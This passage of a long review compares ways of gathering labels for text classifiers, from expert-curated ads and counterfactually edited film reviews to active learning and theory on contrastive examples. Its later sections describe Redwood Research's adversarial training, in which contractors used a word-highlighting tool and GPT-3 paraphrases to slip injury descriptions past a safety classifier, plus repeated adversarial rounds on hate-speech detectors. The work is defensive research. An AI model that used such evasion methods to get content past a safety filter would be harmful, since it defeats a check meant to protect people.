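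Other ways of counting give a smaller reduction. The procedure also needed labelled ads for evaluation, about 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one, and two experts rated each ad. That makes roughly 1,300 and 800 expert judgements in total, or 77 and 125 times fewer than the crowd supplied. Only about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were positive, so the crowd data had about 5,000 positive examples per task. The experts' training data had about 180 and 100, which is 28 and 50 times fewer.

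### How certain the gain is

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, recommends reporting confidence intervals. Krause and Chang give none, but a rough calculation from their sample sizes gives 95% margins of error of about ±0.11 for the larger model's 0.56 and ±0.15 for its 0.38. The gain on the easier task is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gain on the harder task could be.

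Simulations by Google researchers also suggest that these evaluation sets were small. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, found that about 1,000 annotations can be enough to compare two models reproducibly, if researchers divide them well between items and raters. Two experts labelled each ad, which gives about 500 judgements for evaluating the easier task and 300 for the harder one.

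The test ads probably differed between conditions too. Krause and Chang evaluated the crowd condition on the full curated set, but the curated models had trained on more than half of that set.

### What caused the gain

The expert-labelled ads differed from the crowd-labelled ads in how they were chosen, who labelled them and how many were positive. Any of these differences could have helped the larger model. Krause and Chang did not have experts label a few hundred ads chosen some other way, which would have isolated the effect of choosing pairs. They also did not have crowd workers label the chosen pairs, which would have isolated the effect of expertise.

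A random sample would be a weak baseline for comparison, since 450 ads from ordinary traffic would include at most four or five clickbait ads. A fairer baseline would draw ads at random from those the first model had labelled clickbait and those it had labelled benign, in proportions that gave about 40% positives.

The share of positives can distort the scores by itself. A model trained on data with 5% clickbait learns that clickbait is rare and may flag very little. If it flags 10% of the test ads and is right every time, its kappa is still only 0.29, because the experts call 40% of the test ads clickbait. Lowering the model's threshold for flagging might raise its score considerably without any new labels. The smaller model's results are some evidence that class balance isn't the whole explanation, because that model went through the same change and gained almost nothing.

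All of the scores also come from ads that the procedure picked for being confusable. Crowd workers' agreement with experts (0.59 and 0.41) was measured on these hard cases, so their labels on the 100,000 training ads would probably have agreed more closely with experts' labels.

For the same reason, the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. A kappa of 0.56 with 40% of ads flagged means the larger model flagged about 18% of the benign test ads. At that rate, in traffic with 1% clickbait, it would raise about 24 false alarms for every correct flag. The real false-alarm rate must be much lower, since most benign ads look nothing like clickbait, but a test on hard cases can't show how much lower. Pinterest's engineers come closer to measuring ordinary traffic in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). They label sampled content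 with a language model to estimate how common violations are, after checking the model against policy experts' labels.

Kappa would be hard to compare between the two settings. When nearly all items belong to one category, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave the same label to 84% of the Danish items in a benchmark, but a version of kappa for several annotators was only 0.25.

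### A comparison with the same labels

Hakimi and colleagues ran the kind of control that Google's experiment lacks, but on a different task and with other methods of choosing texts. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, chosen either at random or by one of four active-learning methods. The labels came from the same source either way.

When Hakimi and colleagues used human labels, entropy sampling gave higher final scores than random choice for all four language models they trained, but the differences in F1, averaged over the two categories, were only 0.002 to 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, entropy sampling scored higher than random choice for two models, the same for one and lower for one. They concluded that no method reliably did better than random choice.

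They warn that this may not hold for unfiltered data. A language model had already reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and the team had then included extra comments that looked hostile. A random sample from such a pool contains plenty of useful examples. Google's pool was less than 1% clickbait, so much of its procedure's benefit may have come simply from finding clickbait. If so, a simple filter followed by random choice might do nearly as well. Nobody seems to have tested this with Google's pairs.

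The TikTok experiment also gives some support to the opposite strategy of collecting many machine labels. For one of the four models, 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28 and gave an F1 of 0.771. The 530 human labels chosen by entropy sampling cost $44 and gave 0.703, and all 3,800 human training labels cost $316 and gave 0.726. Two other models showed the same pattern, while the fourth did better with the 3,800 human labels.

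Some advertising classifiers already use this strategy. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes one that detects misleading ads on a major platform. The team trained it on about 120,000 labels from a larger model and a small number from people. Specialists corrected the labels of about 2,000 other ads, which the team used only for evaluation. Because training doesn't depend on the specialists' time, the training set can be as large as the supply of machine labels allows.

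### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

Krause and Chang treat the experts' agreement with each other, 0.81 and 0.78, as the ceiling for a model's performance. If two experts give an ad opposite labels, no classifier can match both. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* had already proposed in 2016 that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's score. Its classifiers did barely better than chance on Albanian and Spanish tweets, and the annotators' agreement was almost as low. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked noun phrases and got F1 scores from 0.84 to 0.93 against the official answers. Systems trained on each person's labels scored close to that person.

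A classifier can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other. If two experts share the same standard but each accidentally departs from it on just under 5% of ads, they agree with each other on about 91% of ads, which gives the kappa of 0.81 seen on the easier task. A classifier that always followed the shared standard would agree with each expert on about 95% of ads, for a kappa of 0.90. When mistakes are independent, the highest attainable kappa is roughly the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. A classifier can exceed 0.81 because accidental errors in its training labels partly cancel out. Majority voting has a similar effect. In the TikTok study, pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47, but their majority labels had a kappa of 0.73 with an outside expert.

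Experts may also disagree because they interpret a policy differently, in which case a classifier can learn one interpretation. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the usual ceiling did not apply to a set of brain recordings labelled by a single team, because a model could learn to imitate that team. A high score on such data shows how well the model copies the team, but other doctors might still disagree with the model.

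None of Google's models came near even the lower ceiling, so disagreement between experts can't be what limited them. The larger model closed 44% of the gap between its crowd-trained score and the experts' agreement on the easier task, and 27% on the harder one. The models' small size is a more likely limit, especially since the smaller one hardly improved.

Krause and Chang also claim that expert agreement must exceed about 0.8 for a small curated set to outperform crowd labels reliably. On their harder task, expert agreement was only 0.78, yet the larger model's relative gain was greater than on the easier task. Either the threshold is approximate or some of that gain was chance.

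They promised a later post on how to reach such agreement consistently, but neither that post nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other work suggests that the wording of the question affects agreement. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators in a pilot for a single judgement of hostility, kappa was 0.175. They then split the judgement into whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Agreement in the next pilot was 0.49 on a similar measure, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

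Experts can also change their minds as they work. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts at Google, who refined their definitions by looking for borderline images. The team built a system that finds such images for people to label and uses their answers to revise a written definition. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the system produced classifiers with F1 scores more than 3% higher than those produced when participants looked for difficult cases themselves.

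Here the examples on the screen change both the model and the person's idea of the category, which can be what the person wants. But labels from the first session may then be wrong by the standard the person holds in the last. Wang and colleagues warn that such inconsistencies are especially harmful in small training sets. Google's experts judged borderline ads over five or six rounds, so their early labels may have had this problem. Checking would take little work, because the first round of the harder task contained only about 80 ads.

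## People rewrite a text until its label changes

Google's procedure can find two similar ads with different labels only if both are already in the pool. When one is missing, a person can write it by editing the other. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to do this with film reviews. Each worker received a review labelled favourable or unfavourable and had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, which made a minimal pair. No classifier was involved at this stage, so the worker alone chose which words to change.

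The team sampled 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, leaving out the longest fifth, and had two workers edit each one. The team rejected about 2% of the edits and kept one randomly chosen edit per review. This gave 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. In pilot studies an edit took about five minutes, so 5,000 edits would take more than 400 hours. Workers earned 65 cents per edit.

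A second dataset covers natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors". A worker turned this pair into a contradiction by changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field". Workers edited the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the other two labels, so every original pair has four edited versions. Three other workers checked each edited version. The training set has about 1,670 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones, and the two datasets together cost $10,778.

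### How the shared words cancel

The update formula for logistic regression shows why a minimal pair is informative. Suppose the classifier gives both versions of the sports review a probability of 0.5 of being favourable, and the learning rate is 0.1. The original has label 0, so the weight of each of its words changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05. The edited version has label 1, so the weight of each of its words changes by +0.05. These changes cancel for the bias and for words that occur in both versions. Only the words the worker changed end up with different weights. The weights of "worst" and "3" fall by 0.05, and those of "wildest" and "8" rise by 0.05.

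The cancellation doesn't require both predictions to be 0.5. If the classifier gives probability p₁ to the version labelled 1 and p₀ to the version labelled 0, the weight of a word that occurs once in each changes by

**learning rate × (1 − p₁ − p₀)**

The pair leaves the weights of shared words unchanged when the two probabilities add up to 1, and corrects them otherwise. Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as evidence of an unfavourable review. If such a classifier gives both versions of a horror review a 0.1 probability of being favourable, the pair raises the weight of "horror" by 0.08, towards zero. When Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on originals and edits together, "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the label.

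The same arithmetic also cancels valid evidence that the worker left unchanged. One review said the world of Atlantis "is fantastic", and a worker reversed this by writing that it "is supposed to be fantastic". Because "fantastic" appears in both versions, the classifier learns nothing favourable about it and attributes the change of label entirely to "supposed". If the classifier already treats "fantastic" as favourable and gives both versions 0.9, the pair lowers the weight of "fantastic" by 0.08. Training on many such pairs would teach the classifier to ignore a useful word.

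Film reviews offer some protection against this. They usually express several opinions, so a worker has to change several words, and different workers choose different ones. When two workers edited the same review, their changes overlapped at only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed. So if one worker leaves a valid cue alone, another is likely to edit it in a different review. A one-sentence hypothesis offers less protection, because a single change is often enough to reverse the label.

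### Results on film reviews

The table shows accuracy on the original and edited test reviews for a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
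| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews was no better than guessing on edited ones. Training on both kinds largely fixed this, but the classifier then scored 1.4 points lower on original reviews than one trained on the same total number of reviews, all unedited. The problem was much smaller for BERT to begin with, probably because it had already been trained on a lot of other text.

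Accuracy on edited reviews probably overstates the benefit of training on them, because edited reviews have a recognisable style. BERT, when trained to distinguish them from originals, was right 77.3% of the time. A classifier trained on edited reviews may therefore do well on other edited reviews partly because it has learned these workers' writing style.

Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on a mix of originals and edits gave higher accuracy than training on the same total number of originals. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp. *CREST* (2023) also reports gains on every outside sentiment dataset from adding the human edits, though adding them makes the training set larger.

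The benefit largely disappears with a stronger model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 1,707 original reviews, with and without the edited versions. Adding the edited versions doubled the training data, but accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.0% on tweets and from 93.7% to 91.9% on Yelp reviews. It hardly changed on Amazon reviews or on another set of film reviews.

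### Valid cues that nobody edited

The edited inference data did worse still. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs, and separately on 8,300 unedited pairs from the same source. They tested both models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten other kinds of text, and the edited data gave no advantage. Adding edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but adding the same number of ordinary examples would also have helped.

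One reason may be that edited texts repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) reports that Khashabi and colleagues found edits helped with question answering only when they were much cheaper than new examples, while Bowman and colleagues found that the two cost about the same.

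Joshi and He trace the failure to the valid cues that workers leave unchanged. In their example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. A worker makes it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children matches the premise in both versions, so the edit doesn't teach the classifier that numbers matter. The classifier may then wrongly predict that a hypothesis about three children follows from the premise.

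To test this, they sorted the workers' edits into six types. They built training sets of 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared them with a set of unedited pairs of the same size. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on test pairs of each type, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
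|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements and lowered it on the other five types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Accuracy often varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but the overall pattern is what the cancellation should produce. Training on phrase replacements lowered accuracy less, probably because they cover a wide range of changes.

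Edits gave better results in a parallel experiment on yes-or-no questions, where replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with word-replacement edits raised accuracy on all five types tested. Negation edits lowered accuracy slightly on two types. Narrow edits therefore reduce accuracy in some cases but not all.

Joshi and He also prove, for a simple linear model, that editing only some of the valid cues can make a classifier perform worse than editing none. This happens when the edited cues make up too small a share of the valid evidence, measured by squared strength. They put the threshold at about 77%, but their stated assumptions imply 50%.

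With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the team included more types of edit, as expected if missing cues are the problem. Collecting more edits from the same kind of workers did not have this effect. Edited data was better than unedited data below about 2,000 examples, but unedited data became better as both sets grew. A larger sample of ordinary sentence pairs keeps adding new cues, while workers tend to repeat the same few kinds of edit.

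Those habits can also create false cues. Workers often produce a contradiction by adding "not", and since "not" is then the word that differs, the classifier learns to associate it with contradiction. In the edited data, hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions than in the original data. On MNLI pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change its meaning.

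Changing the training method might also help. *PairCFR* (2024) adds a contrastive term to the training objective, which moves the model's internal representations of similar examples closer together and those of dissimilar examples further apart.

### The original team's explanation

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), published a year later by the film-review team, uses a toy model with two cues. The first determines the label, and the second only tends to occur with that label, as "horror" might occur with bad reviews. A classifier that measured the first cue perfectly would put no weight on the second, but one that measures it with some error also uses the second to make up for the lost information. Edits break the link between the second cue and the label, because they change the first cue and the label but leave the second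 cue as it was.

This implies that replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should make a classifier rely on false cues and do badly on outside texts. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there, and might help. For a linear classifier trained on the original reviews, noise in the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Noise in the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT fits the prediction less well, since noise in the unedited words still lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 for noise in the edited words.

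These results are good evidence that workers edit words that matter, but they don't show that workers edit all of those words, which Joshi and He dispute. The toy model has only one valid cue, so changing that cue is a complete edit. If there were two valid cues and the worker changed only one, the unchanged one would look just like a false cue.

If this explanation is right, edits should also help most when the false cues in the training data don't work on new texts. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns from book reviews to associate certain genres with good reviews. Those associations may be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but still work for audiobooks, where unlearning them would bring no benefit. They call their analysis speculative and leave open why large pretrained models rely so little on false cues.

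### Choosing which texts to rewrite

If rewriting a text takes minutes, the texts are worth choosing carefully. *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines rewriting with active learning in a method called CounterAL. In each round, annotators label the chosen texts and rewrite them to fit a different label.

CounterAL looks for texts that need only a small change to cross the decision boundary. Because the rewritten versions don't exist yet, it estimates this by comparing the predictions of saved copies of the classifier from earlier rounds and selecting the texts whose probabilities vary most. A review that scored 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 has a variance of 0.065, while one that scored 0.5 every time has a variance of zero. CounterAL would pick the first review, whereas uncertainty sampling would pick the second if the current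 copy gave the first 0.7 and the second 0.5. CounterAL then groups the most variable texts into clusters and takes one from each to avoid near-duplicates.

During training, CounterAL masks features that are nearly the same in the original and rewritten texts, so the classifier learns only from the differences. This also masks valid evidence that the annotator left unchanged.

Deng and colleagues used stored human edits as the annotators' answers. They gave every method the same total number of texts, so CounterAL had half as many originals, plus their rewritten versions. When trained on film reviews and tested on tweets, CounterAL reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for random choice and 72.9% for entropy sampling. When tested on film reviews, entropy sampling did slightly better, with 93.3% compared with CounterAL's 91.9%. On inference, with test pairs from a deliberately difficult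 dataset, CounterAL reached 45.0% and the next best method 38.9%. Guessing would give about 33%.

How much of CounterAL's gain over random choice came from rewriting texts, and how much from choosing them, depends on the task. When the team chose texts at random and added rewritten versions, accuracy on tweets was 82.9%, almost the same as without rewriting. On inference, the same procedure raised accuracy from 36.7% to 42.5%, about 70% of CounterAL's total gain.

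In a small timing study with tweets, annotators took 54 seconds on average to label a tweet and 48 seconds to rewrite one. This suggests that rewriting needn't take longer than labelling. But 54 seconds is slow for labelling a tweet, since the crowd workers who labelled news articles in the 2026 study were expected to take half as long. Editing a film review, which is much longer than a tweet, took five minutes.

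### Correcting the phrases a model relies on

Annotators can also show a model which words matter without rewriting the text. In Lu and colleagues' framework, annotators mark the phrases, each up to three words long, that justify a film review's label. Software then makes several copies of the review, replacing 5% of the unmarked words in each. The copies keep the original label because the marked phrases are unchanged. A minimal pair does the opposite, changing the words that justify the label and keeping the rest.

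After a first round of training, software identifies the phrases that most affect the model's predictions, and annotators check them. In one favourable review, the model relied on the film's title, "Soylent Green", so the software added copies of the review with invented titles such as "Gang Orange", still labelled favourable. In another, the model missed the words "fine" and "believable", so the sentence containing them became a separate training example. Unlike the workers who rewrote reviews, these annotators see what the model relies on and can correct a specific mistake.

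RoBERTa did better on all four outside datasets when trained on 100 labelled reviews and 700 generated examples than when trained on all 3,414 original and human-edited reviews. The gain was 10.3 points on tweets (80.3% against 70.0%) and between 0.03 and 2.1 points on the others. Lu and colleagues calculate that their method is about 28 times more efficient, because people mark phrases in 100 reviews at 184 seconds each instead of editing 1,707 reviews at 300 seconds each.

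Most of that advantage comes from using fewer reviews. RoBERTa trained on 100 ordinary labels, half of them chosen by uncertainty sampling, reached 78.6% on tweets. Training on more film reviews seems to have made the model worse at tweets, with or without edits. Marking and correcting phrases added 2.2 points over those 100 ordinary labels on film reviews from the same source, and 0.7 to 1.9 points on outside texts. Results often varied by more than that between runs. The time estimate seems to leave out the second step, in which annotators check the model's phrases.

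### What theory says about contrasting pairs

In principle, an algorithm can learn from pairs with far fewer questions than it would need with single items. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that asks about one item at a time. It receives the item's correct label and a second labelled item, called a contrastive example, chosen by a rule the algorithm knows. The algorithm then discards every candidate classifier that contradicts either label, along with any candidate under which the rule would not have allowed the second item.

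Under the minimum-distance rule, the second item is the closest one with the opposite label. In the earlier example of comments scored for harshness, the threshold for "toxic" is 0.70. The algorithm selects a comment at 0.50, and the person labels it not toxic and gives the closest toxic comment, which is at 0.70. If the threshold were any lower, there would be a closer toxic comment, so one question is enough to find the threshold exactly. Halving needed ten questions to come within 0.001. For a category shaped like a box in k dimensions, two questions are enough, whereas the number of ordinary questions needed grows in proportion to k.

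Most of this power comes from knowing the rule for choosing the second item. If that item can be any toxic comment within a given distance, the number of questions needed to find the threshold grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, just as with ordinary halving. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect knowledge of the rule is often unrealistic in practice. The assumption is realistic in program synthesis, where the same designer controls the software that writes programs and the software that finds counterexamples. Crowd workers only loosely follow an instruction to avoid unnecessary changes, and standard training doesn't use the rule anyway, because it treats a pair as two labelled texts.

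*Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect pairs. The second item can miss the ideal one by an amount that depends on how far the first item is from the boundary. One theorem covers straight boundaries in any number of dimensions. The algorithm requests a label for the centre of the space, then for each contrastive example it receives in turn. If an item at distance d gets a contrastive example within d² of the ideal one, the distances to the boundary are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Halving the distance each time would give 1/32 at the fifth item. The number of questions needed to reach error ε grows roughly as log log(1/ε), plus a term for the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

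The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that a pair's imperfection shrinks faster than its distance from the boundary. Word edits can easily break the second assumption. Suppose two cues matter equally and the worker changes only one. The closest item with the opposite label would change both cues a little, and an edit to one cue always lands at least as far from that item as the original is from the boundary. The algorithm finishes by drawing the boundary at right angles to the last edit, so this boundary would depend only on the edited cue and be 45 degrees off. If both boundaries pass through the centre of a circle of evenly spread items, a quarter of the items would be misclassified. The worker would have to edit the other cue to correct the angle, because further edits to the same cue would leave it unchanged.

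## Redwood Research's injury classifier: people search for its failures

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, showed contractors a classifier's live score and asked them to write texts that it got wrong. The crowd workers who rewrote film reviews, by contrast, never saw a classifier's output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which aimed for a classifier that almost never misses an injury. The team saw this as practice for preventing rare but disastrous mistakes by more powerful AI systems.

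The task was to keep injuries out of stories. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences and wrote a fourth. The classifier scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury to a character, and if the score was too high, software discarded the sentence and requested another. An injury counted only if it was new, affected a living person or animal, and was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did a revelation that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

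### Why uncertain texts were the wrong ones to label

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts, about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rarer in ordinary story continuations. Annotators found injuries in 2,447 (2.4%) of the 100,033 new excerpts in a test set.

The team blocked every sentence that scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty sampling would have selected sentences scoring near 0.5 for labelling, but the filter already blocked those. The failures that mattered were sentences about injuries that scored below 0.002 because the classifier was wrongly confident that they were safe.

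Labelling random sentences would have turned up very few of these failures. The first classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, so an annotator checking the sentences it let through would have found one miss in about 36,000 sentences. At ten seconds a sentence, that would take about 100 hours, whereas contractors who deliberately looked for a failure needed 20 minutes on average.

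Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022) that the team had also tried a form of active learning, in which annotators labelled excerpts that several classifiers disagreed on. The method made better use of each label, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

People had to check whether each altered text still described an injury, even though a fully automatic search would have been cheaper than paying them. Software that alters a text can't make that check, and if it could, the team might as well have used it as the classifier.

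### Three rounds of examples

In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts by hand. They could submit an excerpt if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier classified as harmless. In the third, contractors rewrote existing injurious excerpts using a tool that suggested replacement words and highlighted the words that most affected the score. These contractors had to change the score without changing the label, unlike the film-review workers, who edited a text until its label changed.

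Other annotators then labelled the results:

| Source of the examples | Number used for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The people who wrote examples by hand believed each one described an injury, but annotators agreed on fewer than half. Annotators judged the rest harmless or unclear, so in many cases the classifier had not made a mistake. GPT-3's paraphrases failed to describe an injury even more often. Of the 18,910 added examples, only about 6,400 had a clear "injurious" label.

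The team removed one of the original excerpts for every example it added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 examples in total. Any difference between the classifiers therefore came from the kind of examples, not their number.

### How the team checked the labels

More than 100 people labelled excerpts, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The labellers first had to match the staff's answers on ten excerpts, and staff later audited some of their work. They didn't know whether an excerpt came from an ordinary story or from a contractor trying to defeat the classifier.

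Most of the training excerpts (89%) received only one label. Every test excerpt received two, and a more trusted annotator settled disagreements. Annotators could answer "Unsure", which the team counted as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

The two annotators disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary excerpts and 10.2% of those that contractors had written to defeat the classifier. Most ordinary excerpts are obviously harmless, which accounts for some of the gap. Contractors also tended to write borderline cases, because a sentence that barely counts as an injury easily gets a low score. A misunderstanding with the labelling company made this worse by leaving the test version without an "Unsure" button. Annotators had to give borderline excerpts a definite label, and they labelled many of them "injurious".

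### The time it takes to find a failure

A classifier that misses almost nothing is hard to compare with a slightly better one, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a failure. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
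| After the three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In the main comparison, contractors used the tool against a classifier randomly assigned to each of them every day, without knowing which one. Two other people confirmed that each submitted excerpt described an injury. The thresholds were almost the same before and after training (0.00174 and 0.0018), so a stricter filter can't explain why the search took longer.

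Search time is the inverse of the rate at which contractors find failures. With the tool, they found about 4.6 an hour at first and 2.3 after training. If they know several kinds of failure, the overall rate is the sum of the rates for each kind. That rate would halve if every kind became twice as hard to find, or if training eliminated one kind that accounted for half the finds and left the others unchanged. A kind of failure that no contractor thinks of adds nothing to the rate, so the search time would be the same whether or not the classifier still had it.

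Some evidence suggests that the improvement extended beyond the exact kind of example used in training. Classifiers trained only on hand-written examples and paraphrases, without any rewrites made with the tool, were already harder to defeat with it. Later classifiers also caught more of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones. Rewrites that defeated the last classifier mostly defeated the earlier ones too, which suggests that training had not created many new weaknesses. The failures also became milder, though this finding rests on one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier.

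However, all of these tests used similar texts from contractors with similar habits. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others. Researchers who used the tool themselves tried different ideas and found more blatant failures. One researcher found a sentence in which a character unmistakably died, but it took about an hour, compared with the contractors' 26 minutes. Blatant failures may well have been rarer, but training had not removed them.

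### No measurable gain on ordinary stories

The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the ordinary test set, the same number as the first classifier. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a classifier twice as good would be expected to miss one, and the difference between one miss and two could easily be chance. The test set had 100,033 labelled excerpts, which was still too few to detect an improvement of that size.

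The individual misses are slightly more encouraging. Both classifiers missed a sentence that only hinted at a past death. The first also missed a clear mention of a character who had died. The final one caught that mention but missed a remark that someone hadn't looked well, which could have meant the person was injured, ill or drunk.

Both classifiers had a low miss rate mainly because the threshold was strict. The final one had a recall of 0.999, but it also blocked 24.5% of harmless sentences, so its precision was only about 0.09. This did little harm to the stories, because the language model could always generate another sentence. Human raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half. A website that filtered comments this way would delete about ten harmless comments for every abusive one, and it couldn't generate replacements.

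### What the team concluded later

In August 2022 Ziegler told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate. He thought the definition of injury had been too broad, since it made the classifier decide ambiguous cases that nobody would call catastrophic. He would now define the real failures narrowly and label the training data by a somewhat wider definition, to leave a safety margin.

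A follow-up check by the team showed that the classifier had learned little about the injuries themselves. At a threshold of 0.5, the final classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although annotators had labelled 67% of them injurious. At the strict threshold of 0.002, it caught most of the injurious ones. Training had therefore raised most of their scores enough for the filter to catch them, but the classifier still rated nearly all of them as probably harmless.

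The team came to suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' writing style, as may also have happened with the edited film reviews. A classifier that is more likely to flag text in that style will be harder for those contractors to fool, but it won't be any better at detecting injuries described in an ordinary way.

The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating whatever worked. The team later concluded that many small rounds, with retraining after each, would have pushed the contractors to explore further. It also thought it should have rewarded blatant failures instead of the lowest possible scores.

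### Repeated rounds in hate-speech detection

Researchers had already tried several rounds of this kind on hate speech. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 texts over four rounds, trying to trick a new classifier in each. Classifiers from later rounds were harder to trick and scored better on the project's test sets and on HateCheck, a collection of short texts written to test particular abilities, such as recognising a threat.

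On ordinary comments the extra rounds seem to have brought no benefit. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested the classifiers from all four rounds on Reddit comments posted between 2017 and 2022, and on pairs of sentences in which a newly coined term replaces an older word. The scores are F1, averaged over hateful and non-hateful texts:

| Classifier | Reddit comments | Sentences with new terms |
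|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.598 | 0.645 |
| Round 2 | 0.553 | 0.593 |
| Round 3 | 0.564 | 0.544 |
| Round 4 | 0.592 | 0.574 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that the later rounds did not make the classifiers more robust to changes in language. The evidence is too weak to say that those rounds did harm. On Reddit, the round 4 classifier was slightly better than the round 1 classifier on hateful comments and slightly worse on the rest. The drop on new terms is larger, but that test has only 341 sentence pairs. The round 1 classifier changed its answer on about 12 pairs when the new term appeared, and the round 4 classifier did so on about 22.

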